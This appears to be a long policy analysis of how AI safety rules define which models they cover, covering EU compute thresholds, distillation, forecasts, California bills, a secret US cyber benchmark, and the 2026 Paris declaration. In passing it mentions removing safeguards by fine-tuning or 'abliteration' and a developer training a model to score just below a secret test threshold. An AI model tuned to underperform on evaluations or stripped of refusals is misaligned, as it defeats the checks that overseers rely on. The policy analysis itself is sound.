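Distillation is probably the most important gap. If a model would need 5 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch, a company that got the full tenfold saving could reach the same ability with 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. DeepSeek showed how strong the effect can be in 2025, when it fine-tuned an existing model with 32 billion parameters on answers from R1. That model scored 72.6% on a difficult high-school mathematics contest, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers.

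Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that regulators allow for up to a tenfold saving in compute when they assess reused models. The Commission did not adopt this, and it excludes the larger model's training from the total. It counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, but this may not add much. If a model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10^23 operations. Adding these would bring the total for the 70-billion-parameter model in the table to 7.1 × 10^24, still below the line.

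When a company distils its own large model, the small version could carry the same obligations, because the Commission treats everything downstream of one large pre-training run as a single model. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model ends, but they don't make clear whether a distilled version counts as the same model. For products like GPT-4.1 mini, that question may matter more than the compute threshold. This reasoning doesn't extend to models that other companies distil.

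Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used in the original training, and they would leave it out of the count. But they also cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after training can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Improvements of this size would make the 70-billion-parameter model perform like one trained with between 3 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Counting 1% more compute would barely change its total, so whether the rule includes fine-tuning makes little difference in such cases. Nearly all commercial models get these improvements, so a regulator can allow for the usual ones when setting the threshold, but unusually effective ones remain a problem.

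Other companies can fine-tune a model too. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a company normally becomes responsible for a model it has modified only if it used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, so a company could use more compute than the systemic-risk threshold to modify the model and still not count as its provider. Few would use that much, and fine-tuning with far less compute is enough to remove a model's safeguards.

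In expansion, a developer starts a large model from the weights of a smaller one. The guidelines handle this case better, because the developer must add the smaller model's training compute to the total. The total still leaves out the compute that expansion saves, so a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch could stay under the line if expansion saved a third or more of them.

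The last technique moves computation from training to use. For mathematics and programming, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer could train a model with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation by using 100,000 to a million times more on each answer. Few customers would pay a hundred thousand times more for an answer. High costs would limit mass misuse, but they might not stop someone who needs only one answer, such as a way into a particular company's network. By 2026, developers were treating extra computation during use as a possible source of risk, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Pro and Meta with Muse Spark Contemplating. The EU's threshold would not have required a new test in either case, because the extra computation happens after training.

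Companies could also use these techniques deliberately to avoid regulation. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that the threshold encourages providers to get under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". This contradicts Heim and Koessler's view that compute is hard to manipulate, partly because the two sides make different assumptions about the training method. Heim and Koessler are right that training less with the same method makes a model weaker, but Wachter is concerned about companies that change the method. Most of them already have a stronger reason to do this, because distillation and better algorithms save money, and the effect on the threshold is the same whether or not they intend to avoid regulation.

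The size of the savings is uncertain because, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure it. An official multiplier of ten for every distilled model would therefore be hard to justify, and it would cover many harmless models. Writing effective compute into law would raise similar problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used it as a main trigger and then abandoned it in that role.

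### How many models are above the line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models different thresholds will cover up to the end of 2028. They projected that the world's total computing power for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that training released models would use 40% of that power in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided the training share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median for each year and the range that contains 90% of the results.

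| End of year | Above 10^25, total so far | Above 10^26, total so far | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models crossing the fixed lines grows each year. In the median forecast, 32 models cross 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The count for the relative line, in the last column, barely changes.

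Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is limited evidence that the method is accurate, because they built it on data from the same years and some of the ranges were wide.

Later model counts are a better test of the forecast. Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the database used for the forecast, had counted 24 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024. In April 2025 it reported 30, including six added in two months, and two models above 10^26. At three a month, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the median forecast of 45 but within the forecast range. These counts cover only the first few months of a four-year forecast, so they can't show whether growth continued as predicted.

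The database also tends to undercount models because it includes only notable ones, which have to meet a criterion such as high training cost, more than a million monthly users or record performance. Most models near the frontier qualify, but as the frontier advances, models trained with 10^25 operations become ordinary and are more likely to be missing. The median forecasts for later years are therefore probably too low.

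The number of models with obligations under the Act will differ from any of these totals. Some models above the line never reach the EU market, and others will be exempted or have been withdrawn. Companies can also become providers by modifying a model heavily enough, and the forecast leaves them out.

A steady count would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff. However, if the largest training run reached 5 × 10^26, a line at a tenth of it would be 5 × 10^25, and a new model equal to Llama 3.1 405B would fall below the line despite being as capable as it would have been in 2024. Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute training compute or from its position relative to the frontier. The absolute level seems more important for help with a biological weapon. A relative line makes more sense for unfamiliar risks, which are likely to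 appear first in the largest models, or where defenders can use the best models to protect against weaker ones.

### Who can change the number

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of July 27, 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

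The Act instructs the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms could justify a lower threshold, because they make models below 10^25 more capable, while more efficient hardware could justify a higher one, because it lets more companies pass 10^25. The Commission says it wants the threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models, so it seems more likely to raise it, though it has also mentioned adding further thresholds. A higher threshold would release many of the models in the forecast from the Code's safety chapter, including some whose risks had not changed.

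The Code takes its scope from the Act, so a change to the Act's scope would also change what existing signatories have agreed to do, without their signing again. The White House pledges of 2023 have no such mechanism, and nobody has the authority to decide what "current" means in them.

California set a higher threshold, with a slower process for changing it. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish certain safety information, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology is to recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

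Senate Bill 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given a state agency more power. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and the agency would have updated the threshold from 2027. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft would also have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This fixed reference point would have accounted for better algorithms without anyone having to revise the number, but developers would have needed benchmarks to know whether they were covered.

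| Rule | Line | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | the Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | the legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| California's Senate Bill 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and $100 million | a state agency, from 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | the Secretary of Commerce |

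The federal line was the easiest to remove. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on the results of their red-teaming. It set a lower line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which could have covered some of the specialised systems that the White House pledges left out. The Secretary of Commerce could revise both numbers. President Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025. According to Epoch's data at the end of December 2024, no known model had yet crossed 10^26. By April 2025 two had, but neither developer had to report under the order.

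## The 2026 pledges: a secret US threshold and an undefined one in Paris

On June 2, 2026, about sixteen months after revoking Biden's reporting rule, President Trump signed an executive order with a different kind of threshold, based on a model's cybersecurity capability regardless of how much computing power went into training it. The government has kept the level secret. In November, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris that makes promises about "frontier models" but never defines the term. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models either document covers.

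### From testing agreements to an order

The federal government was already testing some models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests them under agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it early access since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026.

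To build on these agreements, the institute backed a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for labs to share with CAISI any models that have "materially new capabilities" a few weeks before public release. The proposal would require no new law. The institute feared that a formal checkpoint would become a political tool for later administrations. The proposal's scope is loose, because each lab would presumably judge what counts as materially new, but it isn't limited to one kind of danger.

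The White House chose a more formal arrangement, an executive order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a draft from May. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The signed order allows 30. It also adds the Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs CAISI, to the officials the lead agencies must consult. But it lets the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the military, decide which models are covered.

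### What the order contains

The White House order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides that level after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model in development meets the designation and, if it does, give the government access to it. The company and the government can then choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, to help protect critical infrastructure. This part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

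In the order, the 30 days run up to the planned release to trusted partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does. The government could therefore see a model much more than 30 days before its public launch. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and several other accounts describe companies sharing previews before public release, which makes the timing easy to misread. "Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a single afternoon of access would fit the wording. The order has no rule for a company that skips the trusted partners and launches directly to the public.

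This is an absolute threshold, like the EU's 10^25, but it measures ability. It doesn't matter whether a model is general-purpose or whether better models exist, so a model would keep its status if a rival overtook it. A cheap model distilled from a larger one would count if it were good enough at hacking, whereas the July 2023 White House wording would cover it only if it beat the industry's best. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this kind of government benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order. That seems right for cyber risk, since Biden's main threshold had yet to cover a known model.

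The order is weaker for other risks, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold. Biden's order at least had a lower threshold for biological models.

The test also covers only models that somebody submits, and the order has no compute filter like the one Heim and Koessler recommend to identify the others. The largest labs run their own cyber evaluations, so they can roughly tell when to ask for a test. A small company that fine-tunes a model to find software flaws may never think to ask. The result will also depend on which tools the NSA gives a model and how long the model can work on each problem. If attackers give their models better tools or more time than the NSA does, some dangerous models will score below the threshold.

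### The August framework

The agencies finished on time, and on August 4 the White House briefed a group of companies. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement.

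Most of what the public knows about the framework's scope comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Their account differs from the order in several places.

| | Text of the order | Press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | any AI model above the NSA's cyber threshold | closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks |
| Open-weight models | no exemption | exempt |
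| State of the model at review | under development | as close to launch-ready as possible |
| Who carries out the review | "the Federal Government" | officials from across the administration, with no single agency in charge |

If these accounts are right, the framework is narrower than the order, because a model has to meet all the conditions and "state of the art" requires a comparison with other models, which the order avoided. The cheap model that is good at hacking might then be out of scope, because it is behind the leaders at most other things. It would still count if "state of the art" referred to hacking alone, but Nolan's source said that nobody had clearly defined that term or "national-security risk". The sources may also have been loosely paraphrasing the NSA's threshold, and these conditions may add nothing to it.

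Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the policy exempts open-weight models, citing three people familiar with it. Nolan writes more cautiously that these models appear to have been left out. She adds that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

There are practical reasons for the exemption. The best open-weight models were still behind the best closed ones, and Chinese developers, who make many of them, were unlikely to hand unreleased models to the NSA. The government can also download an open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission.

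However, it can do this only after release, when the results are least useful. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A review before release is therefore more useful for an open-weight model than for an equally capable closed one. American companies publish weights too, and some of them might have agreed to a review.

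People also disagree about who benefits commercially from the exemption. Nolan reports one view that it helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles, and another that it hurts open-weight developers, because customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview and so had little chance to argue either way.

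### Models already in service

The order lets developers ask about models "under development". The NSA could run its benchmark on a model already on the market, but the order doesn't provide for any review if that model exceeds the threshold. As with Google DeepMind's rule, the gap matters most when a deployed model gains new tools. A company could submit such an upgrade as a new model, but the order doesn't call for this.

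Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the government acted against a deployed model by other means, banning foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the government had used export-control law, apparently after Amazon told it about a jailbreak. The article called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and noted that acting after deployment disrupts customers everywhere.

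The ban also makes the framework look less voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A company that has seen the government cut off a rival's foreign users has good reason to submit its next model, even though the order disclaims any licensing power.

### The case for secrecy

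The order classifies the benchmarking process without giving a reason. It doesn't expressly classify the threshold or the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported before the August briefing that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework. The administration's reasons must therefore mostly be inferred from the order, which presents advanced AI as a national security matter and focuses mainly on cyber defence.

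A detailed benchmark could show attackers which techniques the NSA worries about, and perhaps which software flaws it knows. A developer who had seen the test could also train a model to score just below the threshold. A column in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues instead that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming. It says this could be valuable for cyber offence and defence, and that any government would want to keep it private. The column accepts that secret testing does little for public confidence and notes that nobody approves medicines this way.

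These are good reasons to hide the test questions but much weaker reasons to hide the scope clause. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts targeted restrictions on details that could help an attacker but finds no justification for withholding the definition of a covered model.

The two are harder to separate in a test of ability than in a compute threshold, because a passing score means little to someone who can't see the questions. But the government could describe the level in words, as companies do for the capability thresholds in their own frameworks. It could also confirm whether open-weight models are exempt without giving an attacker any useful information.

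Nolan quotes critics who want different things. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable federal rules, objects that a rulebook known only to tech companies can't protect the public. Publishing the framework would largely answer that objection. It would do less to satisfy Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who expects a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. He objects partly to the secrecy, but he would presumably dislike a heavy public regime too.

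Representative Lori Trahan objects to who is in charge of oversight, so a published threshold would still not satisfy her if the NSA set it. She argues that AI governance belongs in an agency that people can see and question, and she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership.

Secrecy also makes it harder to check whether companies take part. If a company releases a powerful model without a review, outsiders can't tell whether the model was below the threshold, was exempt, or should have gone to the government and didn't. This is the "null compliance" problem that the California report described. The company can't easily clear itself either, because there is no public threshold it can show its model falls below. The NSA could also raise or lower the threshold without outsiders noticing.

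### Developments from September to December

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. Companies did not have to disclose whether the government had reviewed a model, so the public learned of a review only if a company chose to mention it. OpenAI did say that it had submitted Astra.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. The government quickly released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of substance was redacted. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

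By then the administration had added another pledge, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29. Trump ordered officials that same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Companies monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, internal teams and then outside auditors check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members reviews the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

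The accord is broader than the June order. It includes biological and chemical threats, and its monitoring applies during deployment as well as training, so it could cover models already in use. It is less clear how many of them it covers. Baker Botts mentions no minimum size or ability for a model to be covered, and the accord's subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", suggests that the companies had their most advanced models in mind. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move from the June order's government scrutiny towards self-policing.

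On December 3, officials met the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Those standards could determine which models the accord covers, but the companies will write them themselves.

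### What the Paris Call covers

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron's guests signed on November 9, 2026, is public. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) mentions frontier models repeatedly but gives no number, ability, date or comparison to define them. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency referred to the risks of the most advanced models, which is only the usual loose meaning of "frontier".

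The declaration does not adopt the Seoul definition of "frontier", and several of its signatories never agreed to that definition. It does cite the Seoul commitments and includes a promise to build on existing frameworks, and five of its corporate signatories also signed in Seoul (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI). If "frontier" means the same in both texts, the Paris promises have the same scope as the Seoul ones, with the same doubt about the date of the comparison.

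The promises also differ in how closely they are tied to frontier models.

| Promise | Whose promise | Models | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a common framework for evaluation and risk management | governments, researchers and developers | frontier models | builds on existing frameworks |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | all signatories | not specified | non-sensitive findings only |
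| Comply with safety standards across a model's lifecycle | all signatories | not specified | standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | developers of frontier models | not specified | none |
| Support independent evaluation | developers of frontier models | not specified | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Be able to shut models down | developers of frontier models | models within the developer's control | includes training and internal use |
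| Share information on serious cyber and control incidents | all signatories | not specified | signatories only "recognize the value" of this |

In the promises on disclosure, evaluation and shutdown, the word "frontier" describes the developer rather than the model. Read literally, the disclosure promise commits a company that makes one frontier model to disclosing the known risks of all its models, including small and old ones. OpenAI would then have to tell the public about the known risks of GPT-4.1 nano as well as those of its flagship. This scope would be much wider than that of the Seoul commitments. The drafters probably meant "frontier model" when they wrote "model", since that is the declaration's subject, but critics could reasonably argue from the wording for the wider reading.

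The promise on safety standards could also fill the gap in the definition, because national authorities would decide which models their standards cover. For a model on the EU market, the AI Act's compute threshold might apply. In the United States, the federal threshold is the one the NSA keeps secret. The declaration could therefore require different things of the same model in different places.

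Open-weight models are not exempt. Developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards, including by "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development for research and safety. The shutdown promise doesn't cover copies that other people run.

Five hypothetical models show how the scope of the American and French texts differs. The first four are unreleased.

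| Model | Text of the US order | US framework as reported | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed flagship above the NSA's threshold | covered | covered | covered |
| cheap closed model above the threshold but behind the leaders overall | covered | doubtful | doubtful |
| open-weight model above the threshold | covered | exempt | covered if it counts as frontier |
| leading biology model that is poor at hacking | not covered | unclear | unclear |
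| closed flagship already on the market | no review provided for | no review reported | covered |

The Paris Call best covers the flagship already in service, because it refers to the model's lifecycle. But if better models come out, the company could argue, as a Seoul signatory could, that its old flagship is no longer at the frontier. The US order best covers the cheap model, if the developer submits it and the reported conditions don't exclude it.

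### Who signed in Paris

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch page, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, and Canada's also has Sakana AI and four civil society groups. According to the Canadian page, the statement was still being updated. The Dutch version of the text also adds "verification" to the areas that need immediate results.

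BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The US Treasury Secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color. The June order put him and other officials in charge of the American framework.

Because "frontier model" is undefined, it is hard to know how much some of the companies promised. If a frontier model has to be among the best general-purpose models, the specific promises for developers don't apply to Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, or Synthesia, which makes videos with AI presenters. On a strict version of that test, they might apply only to Anthropic and OpenAI. If each field has its own frontier, they could apply to most of the signatories.

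Most of the early criticism was about enforcement. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, said he did not object to the declaration's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. A regulator would first have to define "frontier model". Until someone does, a company can deny that its new model is one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, and nothing in the declaration would prove it wrong.

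OpenAI and Anthropic also have to reconcile the Paris pledge with the American one. They took part in the secret US briefing in August, and in November they agreed to publish evaluation findings in a shared public repository. The exception for sensitive findings probably lets them do both, but the repository would then leave out the results of the NSA's tests.

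## How much of what people use is left out

Critics often say that pledges limited to frontier models leave out most deployed systems. Whether that is true depends on the pledge's scope clause and on whether "most" refers to the number of models or to how much people use them, since the two counts give different answers. Neither count shows where AI does harm.

### One developer's models in late 2026

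Anthropic's public list *Model deprecations* covers the Claude models on platforms the company runs itself. In late November 2026 it had 16 active models and three deprecated ones, which still worked but which Anthropic no longer recommended. Six of these 19 models form three pairs, each with a Fable version for general release and a Mythos version for selected organisations. Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the two 5.2 versions share one underlying model and that Fable's safeguards block most cybersecurity work.

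Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends the newest models for different kinds of work: Fable 5.2 for the most demanding reasoning, Opus 5.5 for most workloads, Sonnet 5.5 for a mix of speed and intelligence, and Haiku 5.5 for simple, high-volume tasks such as sorting text.

The table below applies four wordings to the list. The fixed-line column compares each model with the best model of July 2023, presumably GPT-4. The other three columns compare each model with those already available when it came out, including models with a limited release. Anthropic signed the July 2023 and Seoul texts but not the September one, so the own-company column is hypothetical. Most release months are inferred from the list's earliest retirement dates, which for the Fable models fall exactly a year after release.

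| Model | Released | Fixed July 2023 line | Moving line | Own-company line | Match or exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (deprecated) | Sept 2025 | yes | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |
| Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | yes | no | no | no |
| Opus 4.5 (deprecated) | Nov 2025 | yes | unsettled | yes | unsettled |
| Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | yes | unsettled | yes | unsettled |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 2026 | yes | no | no | unsettled |
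| Mythos Preview (deprecated) | Apr 2026 | yes | unsettled | yes | yes |
| Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | yes | no | no | unsettled |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | yes | no | no | unsettled |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | yes | no | no | unsettled |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | yes | unsettled | unsettled | yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Sept 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
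| Opus 5.5 | Sept 2026 | yes | unsettled | unsettled | yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sept 2026 | yes | no | no | unsettled |
| Haiku 5.5 | Oct 2026 | yes | no | no | no |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Nov 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Yes / unsettled / no** | | 19 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 6 / 7 | 9 / 3 / 7 | 9 / 8 / 2 |

All 19 models almost certainly exceed the fixed threshold. Haiku 4.5 may be the weakest of them, but it came out six months after GPT-4.1 mini, another small model that was probably better than GPT-4.

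Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 were each the best public model when they came out, according to the Artificial Analysis index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Fable 5 was the first publicly available closed model to reach a score of 323, Fable 5.1 was the first to reach 337, and Fable 5.2 led on December 3 with 368. The Mythos versions get the same marks because they share a model with Fable.

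Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are harder to classify. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, which isn't the same as "overall more powerful". But according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese news report on work by the research firm RedMonk, Opus 5 led one index of practical tasks around the start of September. claudefa.st's *Every Claude Model*, an unofficial guide, reports that Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on all nine benchmarks in its launch table, which suggests it passed the own-company line. However, companies choose the tests in their launch tables, and Anthropic still recommends a Fable model for the hardest work.

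Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fail the own-company line only because Anthropic had already given selected organisations Mythos Preview, a model from a stronger class. If limited releases don't count, both probably pass. The September 2023 text has a stricter standard, the best model a developer has "produced". By August 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model, Model 2, that was stronger than Mythos 5, so a literal reading might exclude even Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the best models Anthropic sells to the public.

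The fixed line leaves out none of the 19 models. The moving line leaves out between 7 and 13, the own-company line between 7 and 10, and "match or exceed" between 2 and 10. Any of the last three could leave out most of the list, but none is certain to. If a model also has to keep matching the best one to stay covered, Fable 5.1 may already have lost coverage, because Fable 5.2 replaced it at the top after ten weeks.

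Every model on the list dates from September 2025 or later, and the six models Anthropic had recently retired lasted about one to two years. The White House exemption for models that existed in July 2023 therefore no longer excludes any listed model. It still matters for open-weight models such as Llama 2, because people keep their copies.

A product can also combine covered and uncovered models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that send questions on some sensitive topics to Opus 4.8 instead. Under the moving line, those questions go from a covered model to an uncovered one. This is sensible, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of helping an attacker, but safety tests of Fable 5 alone don't show how the product handles those questions.

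### Counting use instead of models

Counting models gives a popular chatbot the same weight as a tool that hardly anyone uses. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions that farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone. No frontier pledge covers that model, and few people would want one to cover it.

Usage shares would be more informative, but public ones come mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that by June 2026, the five models that processed the most tokens there were all open-weight. Four came from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Tencent and MiniMax, and the fifth came from an anonymous developer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports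 that open-weight models took eight of the top ten places in August.

Of the four named developers, only MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, and none signed a White House pledge. Measured by tokens on OpenRouter, these pledges probably leave out most of what people use, mainly because most of these developers never signed. Rewriting the scope clauses would bring in at most MiniMax's model.

Other measures favour closed models. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Business Standard reports that 73% of large enterprises have adopted closed models, against 57% for open ones, and that open models lead in tokens but not in the number of requests. One long programming job can use more tokens than thousands of short questions, and cheap models attract such work. OpenRouter's data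 also excludes direct use of ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these figures reached the press through Mozilla, which campaigns for open models and whose chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

Although most of the money spent on AI models goes to companies that have signed at least one pledge, that doesn't show how much of it pays for covered models. Anthropic's list has no usage figures, but it's unclear whether two of the four lines cover Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most work. Both moving lines and "match or exceed" leave out Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic sells for high-volume work at as little as $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $8 for Fable 5.2.

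Downloads are the usual measure of use for open-weight models. The newsletter Technically reports that Alibaba's Qwen family passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face by March 2026, with 153.6 million in February alone. Software often downloads the same model repeatedly, so this is not a count of users. The total also covers the whole family, from tiny models to very large ones.

Hardware requirements show roughly which sizes of model people can run. The weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes and need several of Nvidia's most expensive chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model for a single server scored 10 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. Models that run on modest equipment are therefore well below any threshold that moves with the best models.

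### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by counting the days from when a public closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The gap keeps growing until a better open model appears, so it had reached 93 days by December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

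| Estimate | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Ergo |
| Epoch AI | its own index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | length of task a model can complete | about 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

Epoch AI compares its average gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The last row comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which separates tests with public questions from those with secret ones. The larger gap on secret tests suggests that some open-weight models do well on public benchmarks partly because they were trained on similar questions. Estimates for past models also disagree. The same analysis found the gap smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but Raschka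 puts R1 130 days behind, compared with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B six months earlier.

Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap with what companies use internally could be wider.

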